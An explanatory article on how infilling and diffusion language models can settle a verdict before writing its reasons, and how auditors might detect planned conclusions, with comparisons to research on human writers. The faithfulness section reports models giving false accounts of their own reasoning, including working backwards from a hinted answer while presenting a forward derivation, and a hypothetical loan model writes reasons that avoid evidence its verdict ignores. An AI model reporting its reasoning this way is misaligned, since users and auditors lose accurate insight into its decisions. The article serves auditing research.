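# Detecting planned conclusions in language models that can write their endings first

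## How infilling and diffusion models can write an ending first

Language models produce text by estimating which words fit a given context, and most write in reading order, from the first word to the last. Infilling and diffusion models can work in other orders, so they can write a conclusion before the argument that precedes it on the page. If a model writes its reasons to fit an answer already in place, those reasons may not explain how it reached the answer, though people often read them that way. Detecting planned conclusions means determining whether a model wrote its reasons this way, even though the finished text can look the same if it didn't.

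Suppose a user asks a diffusion model whether bats are blind and requests a reason followed by a verdict. The model replies, "Bats have working eyes. Verdict: false". The verdict appears to follow from the reason, but "false" may have settled into the last position while every position in the reason still held a random word. The reason would then have been written with the verdict already in place. Whether this can happen depends on how the model generates text.

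### One token after another

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive, outputs one token at a time, and each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. The probability of a text of $L$ tokens is then a product of $L$ smaller predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

In the bat reply, the last factor is the probability of "false" given the question, the words about eyes and the label "Verdict:". The model computes the verdict from input that includes the written reason, and it cannot change a token after generating it. The model's internal activity may still indicate the verdict earlier (there is separate evidence on that), but the tokens appear in the order in which the model generated them.

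Left-to-right generation is a drawback when the format puts the conclusion first, because the model has to output the answer before it has written any of the reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday examples of business writing that leads with the recommendation and data forms with a fixed order of fields.

### Filling a gap between two given texts

An infilling model can be an ordinary left-to-right model with one change to its training data. The developer cuts a document at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle to the back and adds special tokens to mark where each piece starts. The model trains on the rearranged document in the usual way. When it predicts the middle, the text from both sides of the gap is already in its context. Researchers call this fill-in-the-middle training. Developers usually rearrange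 only some of the documents, so that the model can still continue a text from the start.

Write $a$ for the text before the gap, $b$ for the text after it and $m$ for the missing middle. The model computes

$$p(m \mid a, b) = \prod_{j} p(m_j \mid a, b, m_1, \ldots, m_{j-1})$$

which is the left-to-right formula with the ending moved into the conditions. Code editors use such models to complete a line in the middle of a file. The same mechanism can fill the space between "Are bats blind?" and "Verdict: false" with a reason, and if somebody changes the ending to "Verdict: true", the model may well produce a reason for that.

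An infilling model writes the middle of a text after a person, a program or an earlier call to the same model has supplied the ending. If the ending is a verdict and the middle gives the reasons for it, anyone with the log of calls can see that the verdict was an input to the call that produced the reasons. A diffusion model produces the verdict and the reasons together in a single run, so the log does not separate them.

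### Diffusion with masks

A text diffusion model starts with a full-length block of meaningless positions, called the canvas, and refines all of them over repeated passes, called denoising steps. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, compares this process to that of image diffusion models.

LLaDA and Dream, two openly available models that appear in much of the research, start with a canvas that has a mask, a placeholder for an unknown token, at every position. In each denoising step, the network reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and any position can use information from any other, to its left or right. The network then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each masked position.

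*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into prediction and remasking. During prediction, the model fills every gap with a guess, so even the first step produces a complete draft, though most of it is bad. During remasking, the model turns some of those guesses back into masks and keeps the rest as context for the next step. The process repeats until no masks remain.

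The remasking rule determines the order in which the model fills in the text. The simplest rule is random. Let $t$ be the current noise level and $s$ the lower level after the next step. Each masked position stays masked with probability $s/t$, and otherwise takes a token from the model's prediction. In a step from $t = 0.8$ to $s = 0.6$, about three quarters of the masked positions stay masked and a quarter receive tokens, regardless of where they are in the text.

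In low-confidence remasking, the sampler, which is the program that runs the steps and applies the rule, ranks the guesses instead of choosing among them at random. It keeps those to which the model gives the highest probability and masks the rest again. This rule could keep "false" very early in a verdict on a familiar myth about bats, because that word is easy to predict. It would probably keep the result of a long calculation later. How often this happens in real models has to be measured. The rule can also be changed without retraining the model. Yu and colleagues ran LLaDA with low-confidence remasking and then with a rule that filled positions strictly from left to right, so an auditor can't determine the writing order from the model's name alone.

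Under the standard rules for masked diffusion, a position that holds a word keeps it. Li and colleagues' formula gives such a position a probability of 1 of staying as it is. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes this as a rigidity of the method, since later context cannot correct an early mistake. If "false" survives the first remasking, it stands, whatever reasons turn up later. (Some add-on samplers relax this. Li and colleagues mention one, WINO, that drafts many tokens at once and masks the doubtful ones again.)

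LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model, while Dream's developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Yu and colleagues found that Dream lost much more accuracy than LLaDA when a prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, and they attribute this to Dream's left-to-right origin. So a diffusion model that can write in any order may still keep tendencies from the left-to-right model it started from.

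### DiffusionGemma, which starts from random words

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*). Its developers built it by further training Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with about 25 billion parameters. Its canvas starts as 256 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and it uses no masks. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls this method multinomial or uniform diffusion and distinguishes it from masked diffusion.

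During training, the developers pick a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 for each 256-token passage of real text and give each token probability $t$ of being replaced with a random one. The model has to recover the original passage. Unlike a mask, a random token doesn't show which position was changed, so the model has to estimate from context which tokens are noise. It learns to predict the right token at every position, including those that already hold a plausible word.

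One generation runs as follows.

1. The network reads the prompt once and stores the result, which every later step consults.
2. It reads the whole canvas in both directions and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position. A temperature setting sharpens these distributions, and it falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the permitted steps, so later steps favour the leading token more strongly.
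3. The sampler draws one candidate token for each position, independently of the draws at the other positions.
4. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one token has all of it. The sampler accepts positions from the lowest entropy upwards, as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1.
5. Every other position receives a fresh random token.
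6. The next step receives the new canvas and, for each position, a vector that summarises the whole distribution there.
7. The sampler stops when the average entropy is no more than 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the step before. The output is the most likely token at each position.

Google recommends a ceiling of 48 steps and gives 12 to 16 as the typical number.

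The vectors in item 6 have no counterpart in the basic masked procedure. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. For position $i$, the sampler takes the average of all these embeddings, each weighted by the probability of its token:

$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

The network puts this vector through a small additional layer and adds it to the embedding of the token now at that position. An unsettled position can therefore hold a random word on the canvas while its vector carries, say, 60 per cent "false" and 30 per cent "true" into the next step. What researchers can read from these vectors is a separate question.

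A token accepted in item 4 can still change later. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the sampler chooses the accepted set from scratch at every step. They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. By step 4 the leading answer was 9, which is right only if 400 itself counts. Over the next three steps the model filled in the square roots of the endpoints, and the answer changed to 8. Neither a left-to-right model nor a masked model could have revised the answer token after filling it in.

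Engels and colleagues also saw runs in which the model did not revise an early answer, even though its reasoning had not yet converged. This was common when a different answer would have had a different number of tokens, because every later word would then have had to shift position. They suggest that correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain until the reasoning is done.

The sampler draws all the candidates in a step independently, so the token it draws for the verdict cannot depend on the tokens it draws for the reasons in that step. The sampler can therefore place conflicting tokens on the canvas together. The small entropy budget reduces this risk by letting few uncertain positions through at once, and the next step can repair any remaining conflicts.

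### The bat reply in four steps

The example below shows the whole procedure on a canvas of eight positions. It uses DiffusionGemma's rule, but the figures are invented. Italics mark random tokens.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *lamp* | *of* | *seven* | *coast* | *blue* | *run* | *if* | *tin* |
| After step 1 | *milk* | *under* | *nine* | *violin* | . | Verdict | : | false |
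| After step 2 | Bats | *tax* | *grey* | sight | . | Verdict | : | false |
| After step 3 | Bats | have | working | eyes | . | Verdict | : | false |
| Step 4 | Bats | have | working | eyes | . | Verdict | : | false |

In step 1, the model has only the prompt and eight random words as input. The label is easy to predict because the prompt asked for a verdict, and "false" is easy because the claim is a well-known myth. Suppose the entropy is 0.01 for "false", 0.02 for the colon, 0.03 for "Verdict", 0.30 for the full stop, and higher for every position in the reason. The sampler accepts the first three, whose entropies add up to 0.06. That total is within the budget of 0.1, so it accepts the full stop as well. The total is now 0.36, which exceeds the budget, so the sampler stops there and the four positions in the reason, on the left, receive new random words.

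In step 2 the network reads a canvas that ends in "Verdict: false". The sampler accepts "Bats" and "sight", though the prediction of "sight" is somewhat uncertain. In step 3 it replaces "sight" with "eyes", which a masked model could not have done, and fills in the remaining two words. In step 4 the predictions match those of step 3 and the average entropy is low enough, so the sampler stops.

The commitment time of a passage is the denoising step after which its tokens no longer change. Here it is step 1 for the verdict and step 3 for the reason. A sampler trace, which records what the model predicted and fixed at each position in each step, would show both. It wouldn't show that the model chose "false" independently of any information about eyesight, because in step 1 the network also computed predictions for the reason, and "eyes" may already have had a fair share of the probability at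 position 4. The definition of a planned conclusion also has to address whether the early verdict then shaped the reason.

Something close to the top rows of the table happens in practice, at least for where a text stops. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first denoising step, most of the words were still undecided, but the model already assigned nearly all the probability beyond about position 55 to the padding token that marks the end of a reply. The finished reply was 50 tokens long.

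Real traces are coarser than the toy example. DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass through the network on average, so a short reason and its verdict can settle in the same step, and then the trace doesn't show which came first. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a second stage of training took the model from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, ran LLaDA with 256 steps for 256 positions, or one token per step. Producing more tokens per pass makes a model faster, and speed is the main commercial reason to build a diffusion model, but it also makes the order harder to reconstruct.

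### Where the freedom of order stops

A canvas has a fixed length of 256 tokens, and many replies are longer. When DiffusionGemma finishes one canvas, the sampler appends its tokens to the stored prompt and starts a new canvas of random tokens. The finished tokens influence everything that follows but can no longer change. The model can therefore settle the tokens within a canvas in any order, but it has to write the canvases in sequence.

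Because the model finishes each canvas before starting the next, it can settle a verdict before the reasoning that precedes it only when both are in the same canvas. In a long reply, a verdict at token 900 falls in the fourth canvas, which covers tokens 769 to 1,024. The model has already written the first 768 tokens when it starts that canvas, just as a left-to-right model would have, but it can still settle the verdict before the 131 tokens that precede it in the canvas. If the reply opens with its verdict instead, the model can revise it only while the first canvas is in progress, so reasoning in the second canvas can't change it.

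DiffusionGemma also has a thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of thought before its reply, and long chains of thought run over many canvases. Engels and colleagues stress that the model is close to a left-to-right one at that scale, and they warn that results from long outputs may not hold for reasoning that fits into a single canvas. The order of writing is least constrained in short judgments with a few lines of justification, such as the bat reply. A future model with a longer canvas would have the same freedom in longer arguments.

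Masked models can also work in blocks. In one test, Li and colleagues gave LLaDA a canvas of 256 positions, divided into blocks of 32 that the sampler filled from left to right. The verdict at the end could not become final until the earlier blocks were complete. But all 256 positions were on the canvas from the start, as masks, and the network made predictions for the last block while it was filling the first. A researcher auditing the model can therefore track its predictions for the verdict long before the verdict is final. This is not possible with DiffusionGemma, because its later canvases do not exist until the earlier ones are done.

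In another test, Li and colleagues set the block length to 256. This made the whole answer one block, so the model could fill any position at any time. Operators can change both the block length and the remasking rule between runs.

### Models in use in December 2026

Most language models still generate text from left to right. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026), an August survey by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes modern language models as autoregressive "by and large". Diffusion models have nevertheless moved from research into products.

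The most prominent commercial diffusion model is Mercury 3, which Inception released on 19 October 2026. Constantin reports that, in Inception's own benchmarks, it generates more than 1,000 tokens a second and is four to eight times as fast as small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* lists customer support, web navigation and tutoring among the model's uses. One tutoring company returns marked answers and hints to students in about a second. When a comment is given to justify a mark, the student has an interest in knowing whether the reasons in the comment affected the mark. Inception also sells Mercury Decide, a version for sorting large volumes of cases into categories.

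DiffusionGemma is the easier of the two to study, since Google DeepMind published its weights and a compressed copy runs on a consumer graphics card. Its developers call it experimental, but the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* already mentions an application that drafts radiology reports. The same weights can also generate text from left to right, so researchers can compare the two writing orders without switching models. Its left-to-right scores fall between those of its normal mode and the original Gemma 4.

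Other current systems include Google's Gemini Diffusion, Seed Diffusion, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and LLaDA 2.1, which has a 100-billion-parameter version. Continuous diffusion models, which refine lists of numbers and turn them into tokens only at the end, are also returning after some quiet years, as Dieleman describes. In *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma*, Yang, Guo and colleagues present two such models from NVIDIA, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that represent each token by 16 numbers and work through the text in blocks. The sampler turns each block's numbers into words only after refining them, so an auditor who wants to find when "false" appeared would first have to work out what "false" looks like as 16 partly refined numbers.

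## What separates a planned conclusion from an early guess

In the bat reply, "false" settled in step 1 and the reason for it in step 3. That order fits a model that wrote an excuse for a ready-made answer. It also fits a model that would have replaced "false" if the reason had come out differently, as DiffusionGemma's sampler allows, and a model that would have written about eyesight whatever verdict stood at the end. To tell these apart, an auditor has to ask four questions:

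1. Can an observer read the verdict early, before the model has written the justification?
2. Does the verdict settle early, so that nothing later in the run changes it?
3. Does the verdict shape the justification, so that a different verdict would have led to different reasons?
4. Would the verdict change if the evidence or the reasoning changed?

An early guess is a verdict that an observer can read early but that can still change. A planned conclusion settles before its justification does, and shapes that justification. A predetermined verdict is a planned conclusion that would stay the same even if the relevant evidence changed. A post-hoc justification is reasoning that a model writes to support a verdict that the reasoning did not help produce.

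A planned conclusion can still be open to correction. If the reasons could have overturned the conclusion but didn't, they served as a check, and it would be misleading to call them post-hoc.

### Why one answer does not settle the others

An answer that a model can give early may not last. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model add four- and six-digit numbers in writing, cut the working off at successive points and demanded the answer at once. The models could often give the right sum straight from the prompt. After the first few lines of working they mostly couldn't, and they recovered only near the end. Dalton counted an answer as committed if it was right at one cut and at every later one. Halfway through the working, no more than 18.8 per cent of runs in any group had reached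 that point. (The cuts themselves may cause some of the dip, since a half-finished column sum can pull the answer towards an intermediate figure.)

An early reading can also differ from the model's final verdict. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked a small model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model to interpret the first model's internal activations just before the recommendation. The reading was "walk" in five of the six "drive" runs examined this way. Six runs are very few, and the second model's readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. If the result holds, "walk" was an early guess in those five runs, and an auditor who stopped at the early reading would have reported a verdict the model did not give.

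A verdict that can be read from a model's activations may not influence what the model writes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations can predict later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useless for the next word because it will help with later ones. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next word also happens to help with later ones. A model that processes "Are bats blind?" may well represent the claim as a common myth just to understand the question. An observer could then read off "false" even though nothing in the model was steering the text towards that answer.

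For a diffusion model, the sampler trace shows when the answer became permanent. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a response answer-first when the answer becomes permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it does. Testing whether the answer also shaped the reasoning requires changing the answer and checking whether the reasoning changes with it.

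Removing a model's reasoning and replacing it are different tests. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on five left-to-right models that had to spot anachronisms. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers flipped. When they substituted misleading reasoning, more than half flipped in every model. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning could still change them. Removal is therefore the more direct test of whether a justification is post-hoc.

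### Why writing the verdict first is not in itself a fault

Write $Q$ for the prompt, $V$ for the verdict and $R$ for the reasons. The probability that a model produces a particular verdict together with particular reasons splits into two factors in either order:

$$p(V, R \mid Q) = p(V \mid Q)\, p(R \mid Q, V) = p(R \mid Q)\, p(V \mid Q, R)$$

An ideal sampler draws each part of a text from exactly the right distribution given what is already there, so it produces the same texts with the same frequencies whether it starts with the verdict or the reasons. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that this holds for any order, provided the text is filled in one position at a time.

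Suppose a model judges loan applications, and the prompt describes an applicant with a steady income and a small debt. The reasons can cite either the income or the debt. The figures are invented:

| Small debt | Approve | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons cite income | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reasons cite debt | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A sampler that starts with the reasons cites income half the time and then approves with probability 0.9, so the probability that it does both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A sampler that starts with the verdict approves with probability 0.6 and then cites income with probability 0.75, so its probability of doing both is also 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The probabilities of the other three combinations of reason and verdict match too, so nobody could tell which sampler produced a set of finished texts, however many they read.

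The verdict-first sampler still accounts for the reasoning, because its 0.6 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, the approval rates after citing income and after citing debt. The right starting probability for a verdict averages over every line of reasoning the model might have written. This is easy for a loan with two considerations, but real models fall short of the ideal on long calculations, where the network would have to finish the calculation before writing any of it.

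In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that the probability of a whole text doesn't depend on the order in which it is read. They then trained 27 small models on neuroscience papers to test whether this holds in practice. Models that read the text forwards predicted it only slightly, but consistently, better than models that read it backwards. Models that read it in a scrambled order did much worse.

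Zhang and colleagues point out that drawing the verdict and the reasons in the same step causes errors even with a perfect network. Here, doing so would pair "cites income" with "refuse" at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, four times the correct 0.05.

Settling on an answer early can also reduce accuracy. Yeom and colleagues gave LLaDA multiple-choice arithmetic with a reserved slot for the answer. It got 86.7 per cent right when they didn't intervene, and 90.0 per cent when they kept the answer slot closed until about halfway through the run. Holding back a token of the reasoning for the same time gave 87.5 per cent. These results give a practical reason to avoid early answers, but a mistaken answer need not have been predetermined.

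Now give the applicant a large debt and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Two models that shared the first table can come apart here:

| Large debt | Model A: approve | Model A: refuse | Model B: approve | Model B: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons cite income | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Reasons cite debt | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Model A approves 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. Model B still approves 60 per cent of the time, so its verdicts ignore the debt. Its reasons don't ignore it: approvals now cite income in nine cases out of ten, up from three in four, as if to steer round the bad news. Every reply from model B may read well, and the two-way formula holds for its table as it does for any other. The difference appears only when somebody changes the evidence and compares. (Even then, equal totals describe the model as a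 whole. Some approvals might have turned into refusals while others went the opposite way, so to call a single verdict predetermined an auditor would have to rerun that case with the same random draws.)

The order in which a model writes its reasons and verdict affects whether the reasons influence the verdict. In a reasons-first run on the small debt, replacing the income argument with the debt argument before the verdict cuts the chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.3. In a verdict-first run on a masked model, the same replacement has no effect because the verdict is already in place. The same text can therefore contain either reasons that influenced the verdict or reasons added afterward to justify it.

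### Hard cases

Trivial arithmetic often produces early answers. When Yu and colleagues asked LLaDA for the answer before the reasoning, it filled in the answer to sums of the form $X + Y + Z$ by about step 10 of 256. For $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$, it took until about step 203 and was almost always wrong. The easy total settles early and may well shape the working printed after it, which makes it a planned conclusion, but it isn't predetermined because it depends on the numbers in the prompt. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) find a similar split in left-to-right models, where the final answer can be read especially early on simple recall questions. An auditor who flagged every early answer would therefore mostly flag easy questions.

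A scientist who writes up a finished experiment has a planned conclusion, because she knows the result before she starts writing and chooses every paragraph to lead up to it. The written argument is also post-hoc by the definition above, since the result came from the laboratory. Most readers wouldn't mind, because a different measurement would have led to a different paper, but they would object if she had planned to announce the same result whatever the instruments recorded.

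When a user asks for the answer first, a left-to-right model writes its reasons after its verdict, so they can't have contributed to it. On a set of arithmetic problems, Yu and colleagues saw the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B fall from 91.8 to 29.4 per cent correct when they asked for the answer first, while LLaDA fell from 69.0 to 57.3. Qwen's justifications were post-hoc because of the format, so the model shouldn't be faulted for them. The printed order doesn't show whether LLaDA's justifications were also post-hoc, since the verdict at the top of the page may have settled last.

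A language model can plan the ending of a line of verse without planning a conclusion. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it". "Rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". The early word shaped the line, but it wasn't a planned conclusion, because a line of verse doesn't offer evidence for its rhyme. The experiment does show planning, for which there are formal criteria, and this makes planned conclusions more plausible.

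### Faithfulness

A model can reach a correct verdict but give invented reasons for it, which researchers describe as a lack of "faithfulness". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasons can fail to meet this definition by including something that played no part in the prediction or by leaving out something that did.

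In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four requirements for faithful reasoning. Each stated step must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance). The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning (causal dependence). The reasoning must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and it must follow proper standards of inference (soundness). Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason wrongly, but they go on to treat all four as jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out of an audit, because a model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately is still faithful.

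Two examples show that a model can reach a correct answer and still give an unfaithful account of how it got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly by a kind of lookup, along the lines of "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, it falsely described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a model worked out the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 without comment and arrived at the right perimeter. The written steps weren't the ones that produced the perimeter, but nothing in that example suggests that the model settled on it early, so unfaithful reasons don't prove that a conclusion was planned.

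A third case does involve a planned conclusion. The prompt for a trigonometry problem hinted that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4, but it wrote the derivation in forward order.

Reasons written from a known verdict are at particular risk of fitting the verdict without explaining it, because many reasons fit the same verdict. In an example from *Recon* (2026), someone orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person didn't ask for water. A model that starts from the order can write either sentence, and both will look fine. Still, a scientist's paper also starts from its conclusion, and it can give a true account of how the result came about.

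### Does "planning" imply intention?

Nainani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measure something more modest than intention when they study planning. Nainani and colleagues, for example, look for an internal feature tied to a later word and check whether suppressing it changes the words in between. One might still object that only something with intentions can plan, and that the word "planning" therefore implies that a program that predicts tokens has a mind. Some of the researchers' wording is open to this objection. Nainani and colleagues introduce planning as a matter of "intentional processes", and Wu and colleagues write "deliberately" in quotation marks when they describe a model preparing for later words.

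The four questions are causal in the same way. They concern what an observer can read, when a token stops changing, and how one part of a text changes when someone alters another part or the evidence. A printed form could meet the definition of a predetermined verdict even though it has no intentions. For example, a refusal letter might have "We regret that we must decline" already printed at the bottom and an empty box where a clerk fills in the grounds for each applicant. The verdict comes first and shapes what the clerk writes, and no fact about the applicant can change it. An infilling model that receives "Verdict: false" from another program is in the clerk's position, and any planning happened outside the model.

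Intent would matter if an auditor were accusing a model of deception, because that is a claim about why the model's stated reasons are misleading. An auditor can find that a loan verdict ignored the applicant's debt without determining intent.

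## What research on human writers offers

A loan officer can also decide first and look for reasons afterwards, and the letter to the applicant may read the same either way. Psychologists who study writing and judgment have long faced this problem. Some record writers at work instead of relying on the finished text, and others measure what people believe before and after they reach a decision.

### Thinking aloud

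Linda Flower and John Hayes recorded people for about an hour as they wrote an essay on an assigned topic and said every thought aloud, including false starts and abandoned sentences. The researchers then labelled each statement in the transcript by what the writer was doing at that moment. Thomson (2026) explains in *the process of writing* that this method has an advantage over asking writers later, because people tidy up their later accounts and shape them by what they think they should have done.

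Flower and Hayes used such transcripts to develop the model they published in 1981 in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*. The writer generates ideas, organises them and sets goals when planning, puts ideas into words when translating, and evaluates and revises the result when reviewing. Any of these processes can interrupt any other, so they are not successive stages. A writer may plan in the middle of a sentence, or drop an essay's main goal because of something learned while writing it. A conclusion a writer announces in the first minute of a recording may therefore be only an early guess, and the researcher has to check the rest of the recording to see whether the writer kept it.

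However, people can report only what they notice. Writers are mostly unaware of how they form a sentence, so the recordings revealed little about it. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, warn that talking while writing can disrupt the normal process or make it more deliberate.

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of composing, which they called "knowledge telling" and "knowledge transforming". Suppose a pupil who opposes school uniforms has to write about them. In knowledge telling, the pupil writes down objections in the order they come to mind, then corrects the spelling. In knowledge transforming, the pupil notices that an objection wouldn't persuade a parent, looks for a better one, and may end up with a different view of uniforms. Only the second process gives the reasons a chance to change the pupil's opinion, but both could produce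 the same essay.

### Keystroke logs

A keystroke logger records every key press and its time while the writer works in an ordinary word processor. The log shows whether the writer typed the last paragraph first, but not whether they had a conclusion in mind before they started typing.

Baaijen and Galbraith combined eleven measures from their logs into two scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that vary together. The global linearity score measures how closely the order of typing followed the order of the finished text. It falls when a writer keeps going back to add to, move or reread earlier passages. The sentence production score runs from spontaneous to controlled. Writers at the controlled end pause longer before a sentence and then type it in long, clean bursts. Those at the spontaneous end pause only briefly and often break off a burst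 to revise the words they just typed.

A sampler trace is a diffusion model's counterpart to a keystroke log, but it has to be interpreted differently. A long pause in typing suggests that a person is planning, whereas a denoising step takes about the same amount of computation whether the next words are easy or hard. A keystroke log also records the order in which every character was typed, while a trace can't show which token came first when many settle in the same step. Revisions differ too, because people usually meant the words they delete, whereas many of the words that disappear from DiffusionGemma's canvas were put there at random.

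### Writers who start from an opinion

Baaijen and Galbraith studied how planning and revision relate to what writers learn. They recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen and analysed the results of 78. Each student wrote an article for the university newspaper on whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. The students first spent ten minutes listing ideas, and the researchers took the lists away. For the next five minutes, one randomly chosen group wrote a single sentence summing up their overall opinion, while the other group made a structured outline. Everybody then had 30 minutes to write, with the sentence or outline at hand.

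Immediately before and after writing, the students rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 to 7. Two judges later scored the articles on a nine-point scale, and their scores correlated at 0.84. Half of the students recruited adapt what they say to their audience and half don't, but this trait made little difference.

The group that wrote a one-sentence opinion is the closer parallel to a planned conclusion, because those students had stated their opinion but still had to work out the order of their reasons. The outline group had settled much of the argument as well as their opinion.

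Two theories predicted different results. According to the older one, dating back to Flower and Hayes and to Bereiter and Scardamalia, writers understand a topic better by working out how to make the text effective for readers. Carefully controlled sentences should then go with better articles and larger gains in understanding. Galbraith's dual-process account adds that writers also discover ideas while producing sentences, by drawing on knowledge they haven't yet put into words. If so, gains in understanding should go with spontaneous sentences, and an outline should reduce those gains.

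Both theories predict that writers who revise the overall structure more will gain more, and they did, with a correlation of −0.24 between linearity and gain. The results for sentence production favoured the dual-process account. In the opinion group, students who wrote more spontaneously gained more (a slope of −0.19 for each unit of control, p = 0.007, on a compressed scale of gains). In the outline group, gains were generally low, and students who wrote with more control gained more (a slope of 0.14, p = 0.03). Spontaneous writers with an outline gained 0.55 less on this scale than those with only an opinion (p < 0.001), but the type of plan made no significant difference among controlled writers.

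So students who had committed to an opinion could still learn something while defending it. This fits the view that writers can keep thinking after they write their conclusion. But the researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed sides, so the result doesn't show that the writing could have overturned the opinion. They also measured the gain only by students' own ratings on a single question. They assigned the plans at random, but students wrote in whatever style came to them, and spontaneous writers may differ from controlled ones in other ways.

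The quality of an article was a poor predictor of how much its writer had learned. Across all the students, the correlation between the two was weak, negative and not significant. Among students in the opinion group who revised the structure heavily, each additional unit of sentence control was associated with a 1.65-point increase in article quality on the nine-point scale. Spontaneous sentences were associated with larger learning gains in that group, but with worse articles. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, attribute this to a conflict between following one's thoughts as they emerge and organising them for a reader.

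Nobody could have told from the two log scores alone which students were following an outline, because neither score differed significantly between the groups. The pattern appeared only when Baaijen and Galbraith combined the logs with the assigned plans and the ratings. An auditor likewise needs more than a sampler trace, though the trace is better evidence of the order of writing than the finished text is.

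### What a poet and a judge reported

Edgar Allan Poe published "The Raven" in 1845 and explained how he wrote it a year later, in "The Philosophy of Composition". By his account, he first chose the length, the effect and the melancholy tone, then the refrain "Nevermore", and only then a story to go with them. He wrote the third-to-last stanza first, in which the speaker asks whether he will meet his dead Lenore again. He says that if he had then written stronger stanzas to come before it, he would have weakened them on purpose to protect the climax.

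If Poe's account is true, he settled a late passage first and it shaped the text before it, but there are reasons to doubt him. He was writing for a magazine about a poem that had made him famous, and no known working draft could confirm the order. Baudelaire, who translated the essay and admired Poe, conceded that it might contain a little charlatanism. T. S. Eliot said that a poet who had calculated so carefully might have taken more pains over the result. Even if Poe was sincere, he was describing the work after the fact, and Flower and Hayes replaced that kind of account with recordings. His example also concerns the climax of a poem, which, like the rhyme on "rabbit" in Claude's couplet, isn't a verdict.

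Hutcheson (1929) admits in *The Judgment Intuitive* that, as a federal trial judge in Texas, he decided difficult cases before working out his written reasons. He studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, then searched for legal categories that would support the result. In one patent case, one side claimed an invention of the highest order and the other saw only a mechanical advance. Hutcheson waited for his hunch, found that there was an invention, and "bewordled" his opinion so well that both sides accepted the outcome.

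On this account, the written opinion was a post-hoc justification. Whether the verdict was also predetermined depends on where the hunch came from, and Hutcheson believed it came from the evidence. He wrote that a lawyer has "a predetermined destination in view" and follows only the hunches that lead there, while a judge has a "roving commission" to find the just solution. The same argument could appear in the lawyer's brief and in the judge's opinion, but the facts could change only the judge's conclusion.

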